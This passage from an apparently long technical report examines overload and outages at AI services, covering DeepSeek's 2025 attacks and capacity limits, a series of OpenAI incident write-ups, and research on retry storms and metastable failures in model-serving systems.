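Neither of the attacks that NSFOCUS timed on 26 and 27 January fell within one of the short outages. Based on the average lengths NSFOCUS gives, all seven waves lasted about five hours in total, while DeepSeek had trouble on and off for days. XLab may have seen attacks that NSFOCUS missed, but Global Times gives few exact times for them.

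During the outage on Monday morning, IsDown copied a notice that R1 was working through the API but V3, DeepSeek's general-purpose model, was still recovering. A flood of traffic that filled the connection to the API should have cut off both models. A fault in V3's service or a shortage of machines to run it fits the notice better, though an attacker could also have sent requests to V3 alone.

Much of the other evidence is as consistent with a surge of real users as with an attack. XLab noted that the peak on 28 January, between three and four in the morning in Beijing, fell in the early afternoon on the American east coast, and suggested that attackers may have been targeting overseas users. Americans who had just heard of DeepSeek would also have been trying it then. Half of the addresses behind the password guessing belonged to virtual private networks (VPNs), which hide a user's location.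 XLab suggested a link between the VPN use and DeepSeek's restrictions on foreign phone numbers. Many people can share one VPN address, so some of the repeated login attempts may have come from real users.

NSFOCUS's *Now Released*, a summary of its report on DDoS attacks in 2025, says that attackers time their attacks to product launches and busy periods to hide their traffic. It gives DeepSeek as an example.

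DeepSeek's records could settle most of this. A network flood fills the connection but leaves the GPUs short of work, whereas a rush of real users fills the GPUs with prompts and answers. Requests that imitate users are harder to identify, but the operator can check whether new accounts ask varied questions and return the next day, or repeatedly send the same request. DeepSeek did not specify the nature of the attacks, according to TechTarget's *NSFocus DeepSeek AI hit with well planned DDoS attacks*. It also did not answer The Record's questions about their source, according to *OpenAI rival DeepSeek limits registration after ‘large-scale malicious attacks’*.

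The attacks probably made that week's problems worse, but DeepSeek also seems to have been short of capacity. The best evidence is the slow service in February, when DeepSeek mentioned optimisation but did not blame an attacker.

### The open database

On Wednesday 29 January, the cloud security firm Wiz announced that anyone on the internet had been able to read one of DeepSeek's databases without a password. Wiz examined DeepSeek's security because so many people were adopting its models, according to TechTarget's *Wiz reveals DeepSeek database exposed API keys, chat history*. Within minutes, its researchers found two open ports (points where a server accepts connections) that led to the database. It held over a million lines of logs, including users' chats, secret keys and details of DeepSeek's internal systems. Fortune (2025) reported that an outsider could also have taken full control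 of the database. Wiz told DeepSeek, which closed off access before Wiz published its findings.

DeepSeek's fast growth explains why Wiz looked, and it probably meant that the logs held more people's chats. It doesn't explain why the database had no password, since heavy traffic doesn't remove one. BeyondMachines' *Researchers discover DeepSeek servers exposed unprotected leaking sensitive records* dates the start of the logs to 6 January, two weeks before R1 came out. DeepSeek was therefore running the logging system before the rush, though the database may not have been open yet. Growth could have delayed the discovery, because a company that is struggling to stay online may have less time to check its security. The security company ANY.RUN judged that the leak was probably unrelated to the attacks.

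### How DeepSeek held back demand, and who paid

DeepSeek entered the surge without the usual limits on its API. Two days before R1's release, Willison (2025) quoted documentation in which DeepSeek promised to try to serve every request and warned only that answers might be slow under heavy traffic. This approach works only while the servers have spare capacity.

DeepSeek protected existing users by limiting registration to people with Chinese phone numbers, which shut out foreign newcomers. The newcomers had not paid for anything, and other companies could offer them R1 because DeepSeek had released it openly. The measure slows growth in the number of users but does not stop existing users from sending more requests. It also does not help against reflected traffic, since an attacker needs no account to send it. It can help against attackers who create accounts in bulk, because each account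 then requires a Chinese phone number.

DeepSeek also suspended API top-ups to reduce the strain on its servers, according to the website CodingMall. API customers pay in advance, and DeepSeek deducts the price of each request from their balance. The suspension limited customers to their remaining balance but did not limit how quickly they could spend it. DeepSeek lost sales, and developers who had built products on its API risked having them stop working when their balances ran out.

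On 26 February, the day it closed the second incident, DeepSeek announced lower API prices at night. Awesome Capital's *DeepSeek Offers 75% Off-Peak Discount to Manage Demand Spike* (2025) gives daytime strain on DeepSeek's servers as the reason. Between 00:30 and 08:30 Beijing time, V3 was 50% off, and the largest discount was 75%. DeepSeek raised no prices, so it bore the cost in lost revenue. Customers in China had to run their jobs overnight to benefit, but on the American east coast the discount ran from late morning to early evening.

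### How DeepSeek manages load in late 2026

DeepSeek offered a discount at quiet times in 2025, and in 2026 it began to charge more at busy times instead. The Next Web's *DeepSeek breaks China’s AI price war with peak-hour surge pricing* (2026) called this the company's first time-based pricing, overlooking the earlier discount. DeepSeek's *Models & Pricing* defines peak hours as 9 a.m. to noon and 2 to 6 p.m. Beijing time on weekdays, and lists half the peak rate for all other times.

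When these prices took effect in August, DeepSeek also raised its prices overall. A million output tokens from V4 Pro had cost $0.87 at any hour. The new price was $3.96 at peak and $1.98 off-peak, according to Engadget's *DeepSeek's AI models are about to cost four times more*. Even customers who moved all their work to off-peak hours paid more than twice as much as before. DeepSeek said it wanted to "allocate resources more reasonably". Unlike Anthropic's peak-hour limits on Claude, DeepSeek's pricing lets customers use as much as they like at the busiest time if they pay for it.

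Prices fell again in September with a new model, V4.1-Flash. A million output tokens cost $0.60 off-peak and $1.20 at peak, according to the technology news site VentureBeat (Franzen, 2026). The model's KV cache takes up a quarter as much GPU memory as its predecessor's, so a server can hold more requests at once. DeepSeek (2026) said it could therefore serve more users at a lower cost. The company also began sending all V4 Pro requests to the new model, at the new model's prices.

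By early 2026, DeepSeek was also limiting API use, adjusting each account's rate limit based on current traffic and the account's recent use. It would not raise the limit on request. Under its *Rate Limit & Isolation*, DeepSeek now allows each account 2,500 concurrent V4.1-Flash requests and refuses any beyond that, but offers higher limits free of charge to customers who need them. If the server has not started on a request after ten minutes, it closes the connection.

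A cap on requests in progress automatically lowers an account's maximum request rate when the service slows down. By Little's law, an account with 2,500 requests in progress can complete 125 a second if each takes 20 seconds, but only about 62 if each takes 40. A limit on requests per minute, such as Anthropic's, stays the same however slow the servers are.

DeepSeek has also been adding Chinese hardware. When it launched V4, it said a shortage of high-end computing power limited how much work V4 Pro could do, and it expected to cut the price once Huawei's Ascend 950 machines arrived in the second half of 2026 (BestHub's *DeepSeek-V4 Unveiled* reproduces the statement). On 1 December, it released the code it uses to run V4.1-Flash on Huawei's chips. *DeepSeek开源生产级昇腾推理代码* (叶, 2026), a Chinese news report, says these chips already serve a large volume of user traffic. With prompts averaging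 98,000 tokens, the median time to first token was 277 milliseconds, probably because the servers had already stored most of each prompt from earlier requests. The median does not show how long the slowest requests took or how long people waited at peak hours.

Agents now account for much of the demand. According to a headline from the Chinese business outlet 第一财经 (2026), DeepSeek said in November that its agent software, DeepSeek Harness, had 1.54 million daily users and consumed 92 trillion tokens a day. That is about 60 million tokens per user per day, equivalent to some 600 requests with prompts of 98,000 tokens each.

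## OpenAI's incident reports: overload from inside the service

OpenAI has published reports on many of its outages, covering the cause, the repair and the changes it plans. By contrast, DeepSeek did not explain how its servers failed in January 2025, and Anthropic's notices often omit the cause. Nearly all the outages in OpenAI's reports began with a change or a fault in its own systems or its cloud provider's, and surges of users and attackers played a small part.

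OpenAI chooses which outages to explain and seldom discloses how many requests failed, so its write-ups are poor evidence of how often each kind of failure happens or how many people it affects. They are good evidence of how a failure unfolds, and they include admissions that a company has no reason to invent, such as engineers losing access to the system they had to repair. OpenAI gives all times in Pacific time.

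### The monitoring service of 11 December 2024

On 11 December 2024, ChatGPT, the API and Sora failed or worked badly for more than four hours. OpenAI runs these services on hundreds of clusters, or groups of machines, and manages them with the open-source system Kubernetes. In each cluster, the control plane decides which programs run on which machines and tracks where each program is. The data plane runs the programs, including the models.

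That afternoon, OpenAI was rolling out a new telemetry service, a program that collects measurements, to monitor the control planes more closely. OpenAI's *API, ChatGPT & Sora Facing Issues* explains that the service's configuration made every machine in a cluster send resource-intensive queries to the control plane, and that each query took more work to process in a larger cluster. The load therefore grew much faster than the cluster. If the work per query is proportional to the number of machines, a cluster of 5,000 machines creates 2,500 times the load of a cluster of 100, because it sends fifty times as many queries and each takes fifty times as much work.

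OpenAI had tried the service on a test cluster the day before and seen no problem. It had checked how much processor time and memory the service would use on every cluster, but not how much work the service would create for the control plane. *Quick takes on the recent OpenAI public incident write-up*, an engineering blog post, points out that software can pass all its tests and still fail this way. Even a trial with some live traffic can't reveal a problem that appears only under full load.

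The overloaded control plane stopped ChatGPT from answering because of the domain name system (DNS), which translates names into network addresses. The data plane can largely run without the control plane, but programs in a cluster use DNS to find one another, and in OpenAI's clusters DNS depended on the control plane. Each machine cached recent lookups, so at first programs could keep using the stored addresses. Those addresses expired over about twenty minutes, and programs could no longer find the others they needed.

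This delay made the outage worse. The services still looked healthy, so OpenAI continued the rollout and spread the fault to more clusters. Once the caches were empty, the machines had to look up every address again, which added to the load on the control plane.

The rollout started at 2:51 p.m., and the first alerts came at 3:13. At 3:16, customers began to notice problems and engineers identified the cause, but the rollout continued until 3:20 and failures peaked at 3:40. Engineers knew that they had to remove the new service, but removing a program from a Kubernetes cluster requires sending a command to the control plane, which was too busy to accept it. The first cluster recovered 80 minutes after engineers found the cause, and the last one three hours after that.

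To regain access, the engineers tried three things at once. They shrank clusters so that fewer machines would send queries, blocked network access to the control plane's administrative interface to stop new queries, and added servers to the control plane to handle those already waiting. Recovery then overloaded some clusters, where many programs tried to download what they needed at the same time.

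OpenAI promised five changes:

- rollouts in stages, with monitoring of the control plane as well as of the services
- tests that deliberately introduce bad changes or cut off the control plane
- an emergency way for engineers to reach the control plane
- less dependence of running services on the control plane
- caching and rate limits for the resources a cluster needs when it starts

Emergency access to the control plane and reduced dependence on it are probably the most valuable measures, because they would help in any future overload of the control plane, whatever the cause. Staged rollouts would have exposed this fault only if OpenAI had monitored the control plane or waited at each stage for the DNS caches to expire.

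OpenAI had a similar failure eight months earlier. *Elevated errors in ChatGPT* (2024) describes how a control-plane service ran out of memory on 10 April. Engineers moved traffic to a healthy cluster and enlarged it, but the added programs sent so many requests to that cluster's control plane that it failed too. The engineers then limited incoming traffic, which gave many users a misleading error message. Afterwards OpenAI adjusted the control planes' memory, reduced the number of calls to them and improved its monitoring. In December, engineers again moved traffic to healthy clusters where they could, and OpenAI reported no second collapse. *Quick takes* cites the safety researcher Richard Cook's remark that every action an operator takes during an incident is a gamble.

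### Capacity that went missing in 2026

On the morning of 10 February 2026, subscribers to ChatGPT's paid plans got errors for 105 minutes. Demand had exceeded the capacity of one of the fleets running GPT-5.2, a model for paying customers. According to OpenAI, the fleet had not regained all its capacity after an earlier reallocation of engines, the running copies of a model that answer requests. OpenAI did not mention unusual traffic, so ordinary Tuesday morning traffic may have been enough to overload the fleet. For example, a fleet of 100 engines running at 85% of capacity would be at 94% with ten engines missing and 106% with twenty missing.

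Engineers turned on load shedding and switched off some automatic retries, because resending failed requests adds to the overload. These steps can take effect before a new engine has loaded its model. The engineers then moved engines from elsewhere and started additional ones. Some of the capacity they moved between service tiers was incompatible, which briefly caused more errors, including on the ChatGPT Go plan. OpenAI promised better checks that each fleet has the capacity it should and that engines are compatible before they change tiers.

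Three weeks later, on 4 March, OpenAI's own scheduling software, which automatically assigns machines to models, removed capacity. A circuit breaker, a safeguard that halts an operation when something seems wrong, had paused some of the software's work. OpenAI explained that during the pause, other automated systems kept queuing changes based on outdated information. When the circuit breaker was released, the software carried out all the queued changes at once, which took several engines out of service. API requests and some Codex requests failed or slowed down for about half an hour. GPT-4o mini was the most affected of the major models.

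Engineers ended the disruption by manually assigning machines to the affected models. OpenAI promised to prevent large batches of queued changes from running together and to detect outdated information sooner. It needs both measures, because running changes separately reduces how much capacity mistaken changes remove at a time but doesn't prevent the mistakes.

A service can also overload while most of its machines have spare capacity. On 14 July, a change to web traffic routing sent far too much traffic to a small part of ChatGPT's capacity, as a configuration mismatch had done to Claude in January. Many people could not load the website or sign in. OpenAI reversed the change after 39 minutes, and the service recovered about a minute later. The repair was much faster than in December 2024, partly because the overload had not cut engineers off from the controls. OpenAI promised to limit how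 much traffic one change can move and to show engineers the effect of a change before they confirm it.

### The rate limiter of 2 June 2026

To enforce a rate limit, a service needs a record of how much each account has already used. If the system that supplies this record stops working, the service can't check whether a request is within the limit. It then either accepts the request, which engineers call failing open, or refuses it, which they call failing closed. The better choice depends on whether it does more harm to turn away a legitimate request or to accept one that should have been refused.

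On the evening of 2 June, OpenAI rolled out a configuration that caused an internal service to connect repeatedly to a shared system. These connections used up capacity in infrastructure that several other services needed. ChatGPT users had trouble logging in and holding conversations, and some API requests waited longer before the model began to process them.

Codex failed in a different way when a separate system that supported its rate limits became unhealthy. Codex then treated valid requests as if they were over the limit. OpenAI reported that Codex refused them with code 429, which means "too many requests". Codex had failed closed, although OpenAI did not use that term.

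As a result, customers could not use Codex even though they had allowance left and GPUs may have been free to do the work. The error code also suggested the wrong cause. A developer who receives a 429 has reason to check the account's usage, slow down the program or buy more credits, none of which would have helped. Code 503, which means that a service is unavailable, would at least have indicated a fault at OpenAI.

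Failing open has risks too. Without working limits, a few customers running many agents could take capacity from everyone else, and the fault in the limiter could lead to a shortage of GPUs. OpenAI might also lose revenue from the credits customers buy for extra use.

OpenAI introduced a temporary fix that stopped the wrongful refusals while the system behind the limits recovered. This amounted to failing open, unless the fix included some other limit. Codex was working again by about 10:35 p.m., 49 minutes after the trouble began, while ChatGPT and the API took until 12:01 a.m. OpenAI did not report that the fix overloaded Codex. Failing open therefore seems to have done less harm that night than continuing the refusals would have, although it could be riskier at a busier hour.

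A server could also take a middle course, either using the last known counts for a few minutes or applying a rough limit of its own. If ten servers share an account's limit of 60 requests a minute, each could allow six until the shared count returns. Some customers would be allowed slightly too many or too few requests, but a broken counter would neither block everyone nor remove every limit.

OpenAI promised stricter checks on configuration changes, more resilient shared systems and better detection of overload. These changes would make the limiter less likely to lose its data, but OpenAI did not say what Codex will do if that happens again.

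### Login checks and the data leak of March 2023

A login check should usually fail closed, because failing open could let a stranger read someone's conversations. But a service can often skip the check for people who have already passed it. On 21 July 2026, a provider's unintended maintenance and two database restarts prevented people from logging in, first for about 22 minutes and then for 10. According to OpenAI, users already signed in could keep using ChatGPT. On 19 August, an incompatible configuration caused errors for some signed-in users too, because the affected systems verified requests as well as logins. OpenAI promised to enable ChatGPT to keep verifying logins and requests when related systems fail.

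In the outage of 20 April 2026, a temporary disruption overloaded a system that authorises ChatGPT requests, and the service's handling of retries, caching and routing made the overload worse. Some users had to log in again, although the fault was in OpenAI's systems and not in their sessions. These unnecessary logins added load to login systems that were already having problems. OpenAI promised to stop such faults from triggering unnecessary logins.

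One of OpenAI's repairs on 20 April was to store the results of authorisation checks for longer, so that ChatGPT needed fewer new ones. This is a small step towards failing open, because someone whose access had just ended might keep it until the stored result expired. But millions of others wouldn't need a fresh check from an overloaded system.

On 20 March 2023, some ChatGPT users could see the titles of other people's conversations because a server accepted data without checking whose it was. OpenAI's *March 20 ChatGPT outage* traces this to a bug in redis-py, an open-source library that OpenAI's servers used to reach Redis. OpenAI kept user information in Redis for fast access, so that its servers didn't have to query the main database for every request.

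The servers shared a pool of connections to Redis. A server sent a request down a connection, read the reply and returned the connection to the pool. If it cancelled the request after sending it but before reading the reply, the reply stayed in the connection. The next request to use that connection could receive data meant for somebody else. The leftover data was usually of the wrong type and caused an error, but sometimes the type matched and the server accepted another user's data as valid.

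At 1 a.m. on 20 March, OpenAI made a change to its server that inadvertently caused a spike in cancelled requests, which gave the bug many more chances to occur. OpenAI did not attribute the spike to heavy traffic, but overload can also increase cancellations because programs often cancel requests that take too long. One of OpenAI's repairs was to make its Redis cluster more robust under extreme load.

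The bug may also have shown some users the first message of someone else's new conversation, and exposed payment details of 1.2% of the ChatGPT Plus subscribers who were active during a nine-hour period. They included names, email and payment addresses, card types, expiry dates and the last four digits of card numbers, but never full card numbers. To see them, a subscriber had to open a misdirected confirmation email or visit the subscription page at the wrong moment, so OpenAI believed that very few people's details had reached anyone else.

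OpenAI took ChatGPT offline, fixed the bug and added a check that data from Redis belongs to the user who requested it. Refusing mismatched data means the user gets an error and may have to try again, but this is a minor problem compared with showing them a stranger's details.

### The denial-of-service defences of 23 July 2026

On 23 July 2026, a cloud provider's maintenance error caused an outage at OpenAI, and a defence against attacks prolonged it. At 7:44 a.m., the provider's maintenance system extended routine work to network devices it should have left alone. This removed routes that carried traffic into and out of one of the provider's regions, so OpenAI's services could no longer reliably reach the systems they depended on. ChatGPT, the API, Codex and features that handle files all produced errors.

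OpenAI's engineers began moving traffic away from the region just over an hour later. The provider reversed its change, and the network recovered at 11:16 or 11:26 a.m. (OpenAI gives both times). The provider's automatic defences against DDoS attacks then switched on in additional regions and dropped traffic, causing a second wave of errors. Engineers worked with the provider to lift the defences around critical systems and raise network limits. All services had recovered by 2:26 p.m., about three hours after the provider fixed the original fault.

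OpenAI did not explain why the defences reacted, but the recovery probably looked like an attack. When a network comes back, programs reconnect and resend failed requests, and OpenAI had also moved much of its traffic to other routes. A filter that looks for sudden increases in volume could misclassify this as a flood. This explanation fits OpenAI's planned changes, which include better capacity planning for busy network links, alerts when traffic approaches a limit and more narrowly targeted DDoS defences.

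Unlike on 2 June, OpenAI did not report that the defences were broken. They worked but apparently treated legitimate traffic as hostile. The choice is still between refusing doubtful traffic and letting it through. By refusing it, the provider prolonged the outage and extended its effects to more regions. But a provider that switched off its defences after every network failure would leave its customers exposed when they had the least capacity to spare. Attackers might exploit that, since NSFOCUS found that they already choose busy periods to hide their traffic.

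Lifting the defences only where they blocked critical systems was a compromise between the two. It took hours partly because the defences belonged to the provider and OpenAI could not change the settings itself. A company that rents its network also relies on the provider to judge what counts as an attack.

Customers knew little of this at the time. BTW Media, a technology news site, noted during the outage that OpenAI had not disclosed the provider, the cause, the region, the failure rate or the number of customers affected. OpenAI's later write-up explained the cause but still omitted the provider's name, the failure rate and the number of customers. University of Colorado OIT's *Service Restored* (2026) advised users who got an error to wait a few minutes and try again. The university's IT office could offer little else, because it controlled neither OpenAI nor the provider.

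### Two other protections tested that July

Rejecting requests can also keep an overload from getting worse. On 19 July, cloud maintenance made one copy of a database for an internal identity service unavailable. The remaining copies in that region could not handle the load. As their requests slowed or failed, the caches became less effective and sent even more work to related systems. Automatic failover moved too little traffic to other regions. OpenAI's protective controls then began rejecting requests to prevent further overload.

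Some people could not load or continue their conversations, but the controls may have prevented a wider failure. Engineers began redirecting traffic by hand at 7:46 a.m., 38 minutes after the trouble started, and service returned to normal 19 minutes later. Earlier failover would have made most of the refusals unnecessary. OpenAI promised to improve the automatic failover and to check that each region can survive the loss of a database copy.

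On 25 July, a configuration released by OpenAI disrupted logins, conversations and image generation because it was incompatible with the version of an internal service then in use. Engineers restored the old configuration within an hour and tried to block the faulty one. A bug in the deployment system kept the block from working properly, and about an hour and a half later an automatic deployment installed the faulty configuration again. OpenAI reversed it a second time, blocked it correctly and later fixed the bug.

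The Next Web's *OpenAI hit by another outage as ChatGPT, Codex, and APIs stumble together* (2026) reports that users who got error 503 that day could see an internal label ending in "circuit_open". The label suggests that a circuit breaker had cut off requests to a failing service. OpenAI's write-up indicates that the service behind the breaker was itself failing, so sending it more requests would probably not have produced any more answers.

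### Short notices and uptime figures

OpenAI's notices for several outages in the autumn of 2026 contain much less information than its write-ups. On Friday 25 September, Codex stopped working for many users. 新智元's *OpenAI黑色星期五！Codex全面宕机，硅谷码农提前“过节”* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes a developer who was disconnected at 3:46 p.m. and tried five times to reconnect. Each time he got error 401, which normally means an invalid login or key. People who did not use a key were cut off too. Service returned 68 minutes after he first asked on social media whether Codex was down.

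Prismix's *Issues with Codex* (2026) reproduces notices in which OpenAI blamed an "internal issue" and later advised users to log in with an API key. That workaround suggests a fault in one login method rather than a shortage of GPUs, but OpenAI did not confirm this in the notices.

On 9 November, OpenAI's *Elevated Errors On API* (2026) listed 14 affected parts of the API and said only that engineers had identified the errors and were working on a fix. On 25 November, ChatGPT had problems for 4 hours and 24 minutes, according to IsAIDownNow's *ChatGPT problems on 25 November 2026* (2026). The official updates it lists mention errors across several plans but no cause. On 1 December, Schenck's *OpenAI confirms ChatGPT service disruption. Here's what's happening* (2026) reported problems with chats and a feature called Dots, also without giving a cause. OpenAI had already applied a possible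 fix by then. A surge, a faulty change or a problem at a provider could have caused these outages, and an error message alone is not enough to tell which.

Uptime percentages don't supply the missing information. OpenAI's status page has listed ChatGPT's overall uptime as 99.26%, although each of its 16 components was available at least 99.55% of the time. The components' downtime adds up to about 0.8%, close to the 0.74% for ChatGPT as a whole, so OpenAI seems to count ChatGPT as down whenever any component is failing. Conversations were available 99.95% of the time, so someone who only chats would have had about a fifteenth of the downtime that the overall figure suggests.

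The figures can also understate an outage's effect on the people it hit. OpenAI notes that it combines all subscription tiers, models and types of error. A failure in a single fleet for paying users, like the one on 10 February, may hardly change the average even if many of those users could not get an answer.

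## Retries that keep an overloaded server down

OpenAI's engineers switched off some automatic retries in February 2026 to avoid adding to an overload. Retries can also keep a server down after the original problem has gone, even if it is receiving fewer new requests than it could normally handle. This is a metastable failure, a term that Bronson and colleagues introduced in *Metastable Failures in Distributed Systems* (2021).

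In *Metastable Failures in the Wild*, Huang, Magnusson and colleagues (2022) describe a metastable failure as starting in a vulnerable state, where the service can handle its normal load but not the extra work that an overload creates. A trigger then overloads the service, for example a surge of users or a faulty update that removes capacity. After the trigger ends, a feedback loop called a sustaining effect keeps the service overloaded, as when retries cause more retries. Bronson and colleagues, quoted by Brooker (2021) on his engineering blog, call this loop the root cause because many different triggers can lead to the same failure.

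Huang and colleagues searched hundreds of public incident reports and studied 22 metastable failures at 11 organisations, including Google, Amazon and Microsoft. Retries sustained more than half of them. Outages of 4 to 10 hours were the most common, and the longest lasted over three days. Engineers' mistakes and hidden bugs helped trigger about 45% of the failures, and surges in load about 35%. Companies publish reports mainly on serious outages, so the sample is a poor guide to how often milder cases occur.

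Huang and colleagues also proved a simple rule for when a service is safe from such failures:

safe load = capacity / largest amplification

If clients send each request up to four times, retries can quadruple the load, so the service is safe only below 25% of its capacity. The official OpenAI and Anthropic libraries retry twice by default, which puts the limit at a third of capacity. Few operators could afford to leave two thirds of their GPUs idle, so most AI services probably run in a vulnerable state much of the time. They fail only if a trigger is large enough and lasts long enough.

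Amplification is worse when a request passes through several services and each one retries. Three attempts at each of two steps can produce nine requests at the last service. Mehan and Saluja (2026), in *Retry Amplification in Distributed Systems*, simulated a chain of five services in which three were failing 60% of their requests. Without retries, 55.4% of requests succeeded. With three retries, only 41.5% did, even though the clients waited longer after each failure. The retries increased the load by only about a third because full queues discarded the excess. But they

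took up places in those queues that new requests could have used.

### When a retry storm can occur

The simple queue described earlier, which has no retries, cannot fail in this way. *Formal Analysis of Metastable Failures in Software Systems* (Alvaro, Isaacs and colleagues, 2025) shows that when load is below capacity, a full queue empties in a time proportional to its length, and when load is above capacity, it stays full. With retries, the same load can leave a server nearly empty or nearly full for a long time, depending on how full its queue was at the start.

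In one simulation, a server could answer 10 requests a second and normally received 9.5. Its clients waited 9 seconds for an answer before retrying, up to three times. Arrivals rose to 20 a second for 200 seconds and then returned to 9.5, but the queue was still full ten minutes later. The server was working at full speed on requests whose clients had stopped waiting.

A server that handles 10 requests a second takes 9 seconds to clear a queue of 90, so a client with a 9-second timeout will usually give up before its turn if it joins a longer queue. With the queue limited to 100, the server was prone to metastable failure when clients' timeouts were between 5 and 10 seconds. Clients with timeouts longer than 10 seconds would usually get an answer even from a full queue. Cutting arrivals to 8 a second soon restored service. Alvaro and colleagues also proved that the queue in their model always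 empties eventually, but this can take far longer than an operator could accept.

A long queue can keep a server overloaded after a surge ends, even if the server has plenty of spare capacity. In *Analyzing Metastable Failures* (Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues, 2025), researchers at Amazon Web Services (AWS) and elsewhere simulated a server that normally received 5 requests a second and could answer 10. Clients waited 5 seconds for an answer before retrying, up to five times. After a ten-minute surge to 15 requests a second, a server that let 150 requests wait was still overloaded half an hour later, whereas one that let 35 wait recovered. A full queue of 150 takes 15 seconds to clear, so clients time out and retry before they get an answer, but a queue of 35 clears in 3.5 seconds, within the timeout.

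A retry storm therefore becomes possible when retries can push the normal load past capacity and the queue can grow long enough for clients to time out. Whether one happens also depends on the order in which the server handles requests. Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues (2026) proved in *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures* that a metastable failure requires a loop in which parts of a system disturb one another as they recover, but that such a loop need not cause a failure. In a retry storm, clients resend their requests, which lengthens the server's queue. The server then spends time on old retries while newer requests time out. By their analysis, the server could avoid this by handling first attempts before retries. Clients could also prevent it by waiting longer after each failure (exponential backoff).

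In *RetryGuard* (2025), Tavori, Bremler-Barr and colleagues argue that backoff does not work in a prolonged overload. Their situation differs from the model of Farahbakhsh and colleagues, in which new requests have fallen below capacity, so a pause lets the server clear its queue. Tavori and colleagues studied services in which one part gains capacity much more slowly than another, so the slower part is still full when a client retries a few seconds later. In one of their tests on Amazon's cloud, a database took nearly 20 minutes to adapt to a jump in traffic. Meanwhile, retries raised the average running time of the program calling the database by as much as 2,000%.

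Tavori and colleagues also point out that a short denial-of-service attack could start a retry storm that continues without further action by the attacker. DeepSeek has not said whether retries prolonged its trouble in January 2025.

Clients that all wait the same time before retrying, such as one second, can also overload a service in waves. *Failure Atlas* (Pandey and Singh, 2026) ran 100 agents at once and simulated a brief fault at the model provider. The agents all retried after the same interval and exceeded the provider's rate limit together each time. A quarter of the requests failed for good. The usual remedy is jitter, a random variation in the delay. Mehan and Saluja examined 113 retry settings in 23 open-source Python projects and found that only one used jitter, while 35 retried with no delay.

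### A surge of 107 seconds on one GPU

These studies treat the server as a queue and don't examine what happens inside a server that runs a language model. Zhang and Wang (2026) examined this in *Cancellation Is Not Enough*, using vLLM on a single Nvidia H100 GPU. They tested three small open models (Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen3-14B and Llama-3.1-8B) and measured Qwen2.5-7B in the most detail.

The test client sent prompts of about 12,000 tokens and typically received answers of about 300 tokens. If it had no complete answer after 120 seconds, it disconnected, paused for up to 3 seconds and sent the same request again, making at most four attempts in total. Zhang and Wang count a request and its retries as one "call".

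Calls arrived at 0.6 times the server's capacity for two minutes, rose to 2.7 times capacity for 107 seconds, and then returned to 0.6 for twelve minutes. For Qwen2.5-7B, capacity was 2.78 calls a second. During the surge, work arrived faster than the server could complete it by 1.7 times its capacity:

backlog = (2.7 − 1) × 107 s ≈ 182 s of work at full capacity

After the surge, new calls used 0.6 of the capacity, which left 0.4 for the backlog:

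time to clear the backlog = 182 s / 0.4 ≈ 455 s

Even without retries, then, the server needed more than seven minutes to catch up. But a call that joined the queue at the end of the surge faced a wait of about 182 seconds, and its client would give up after 120. If every call makes four attempts, the load after the surge becomes:

load with retries = 4 × 0.6 = 2.4 times capacity

This is almost as high as the surge itself, so the server stays overloaded although the number of new calls has returned to normal.

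Zhang and Wang ran the test with and without retries. They also varied whether vLLM cancelled its work on a request when the client disconnected. The results for Qwen2.5-7B were as follows, counting any call that received its full answer within 14 minutes.

| Retries | Cancellation | Calls after the surge that were answered | Service recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off | Off | 72–75% | 480–540 s after the surge |
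| Off | On | 89–91% | 360 s after the surge |
| On | Off | None | Not within 12 minutes |
| On | On | 13–15% | Not within 12 minutes |

Without retries, some calls timed out and were lost, but service returned at about the calculated time. With retries and no cancellation, vLLM answered none of the calls that arrived after the surge, even though it was completing requests at 95–98% of its capacity. An operator watching only throughput would have seen nothing wrong. About three quarters of the requests vLLM accepted were retries.

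The other two models also recovered without retries and failed to recover with them. Across the tests that combined retries with cancellation and used no other control, clients received answers to 12–38% of the calls made after the surge.

Smaller surges did less harm. A surge to 1.5 times capacity left about 54 seconds of work, well under the 120-second timeout, and all three models recovered despite retries. A surge to twice capacity left about 107 seconds of work, and two models recovered but Qwen2.5-7B did not. Zhang and Wang ran each of these tests only once.

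The timeout also limits how far the results apply to other services. OpenAI's Python library waits up to 600 seconds by default and restarts the timer whenever new data arrives. Clients with such a long timeout would need a backlog of about ten minutes to start the same loop. The tests used random tokens as prompts, and the model was much smaller than those that commercial services run on many GPUs. Zhang and Wang did not test several servers behind a load balancer, where a retry might reach a less busy machine.

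### Why cancelling abandoned requests was not enough

Cancellation seems like the natural remedy because it stops the server from working for clients that have left. In the detailed traces of Qwen2.5-7B, every recorded cancellation came less than half a second after the client left.

The retries reached the GPU too late for this to help. The queue held about 120 seconds' worth of attempts, so a retry that joined the back reached the front just as its own 120-second timeout was about to expire. The retries that vLLM did start typically had less than half a second left. vLLM began to process the prompt, the client timed out, and vLLM dropped the work. The client then sent the call to the back of the queue again.

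Requests that vLLM later aborted accounted for 79–85% of the prompt tokens it processed. vLLM had already sent a quarter to a half of that work to the GPU when the cancellation came, so it could not stop that part. All the prompts began with the same 2,000 tokens, which vLLM had stored, but it had to process the other 10,000 or so from scratch on every retry.

Processing prompts in pieces of at most 2,048 tokens, instead of 8,192, reduced the GPU work that vLLM could not stop. The share of calls answered after the surge rose from 13–16% to 21–24%, but service still did not recover. The retries reached the GPU as late as before.

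With cancellation on, vLLM completed requests at less than 1% of its capacity for most of the period after the surge, compared with 95–98% with cancellation off. Most of its work went into prompts it then abandoned, rather than into finishing answers that nobody was waiting for. It delivered most of the 13–15% only after new calls had stopped arriving.

vLLM's own count of prompt tokens left out much of this work. It adds a prompt to the count only when the first token of the answer appears, so it misses any prompt aborted before then. Over a whole run, it missed between a third and a half of the prompt tokens processed. In the last four minutes before new calls stopped, it missed 86–94% with the larger pieces. An automatic system that used this count to decide how many machines to run could have removed some of them in the middle of an overload. vLLM also counts prompts when it admits them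 to the running batch, so an operator can detect the problem by comparing the two counts.

### Which calls each remedy saves

A retry budget limits retries to a set share of the traffic. *Retry Budgets* (Oliver, 2016) describes an early one in Finagle, a Twitter software library. By default, it allows retries equal to 20% of requests plus at least 10 a second. That minimum may be harmless for a web service that handles thousands of requests a second, but it is more than three times the capacity of the GPU in Zhang and Wang's test. They used a budget of 10% without a minimum. This keeps the load at no more than 1.1 times the number of new calls, so by Huang and colleagues' rule, a service is safe up to about 91% of its capacity.

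Request coalescing instead attaches a retry to the work already under way for the same call. A proxy program between the clients and the server recognises the retry and passes on the answer from the beginning. The server does the work once, and the client gets the result even though its first attempt timed out.

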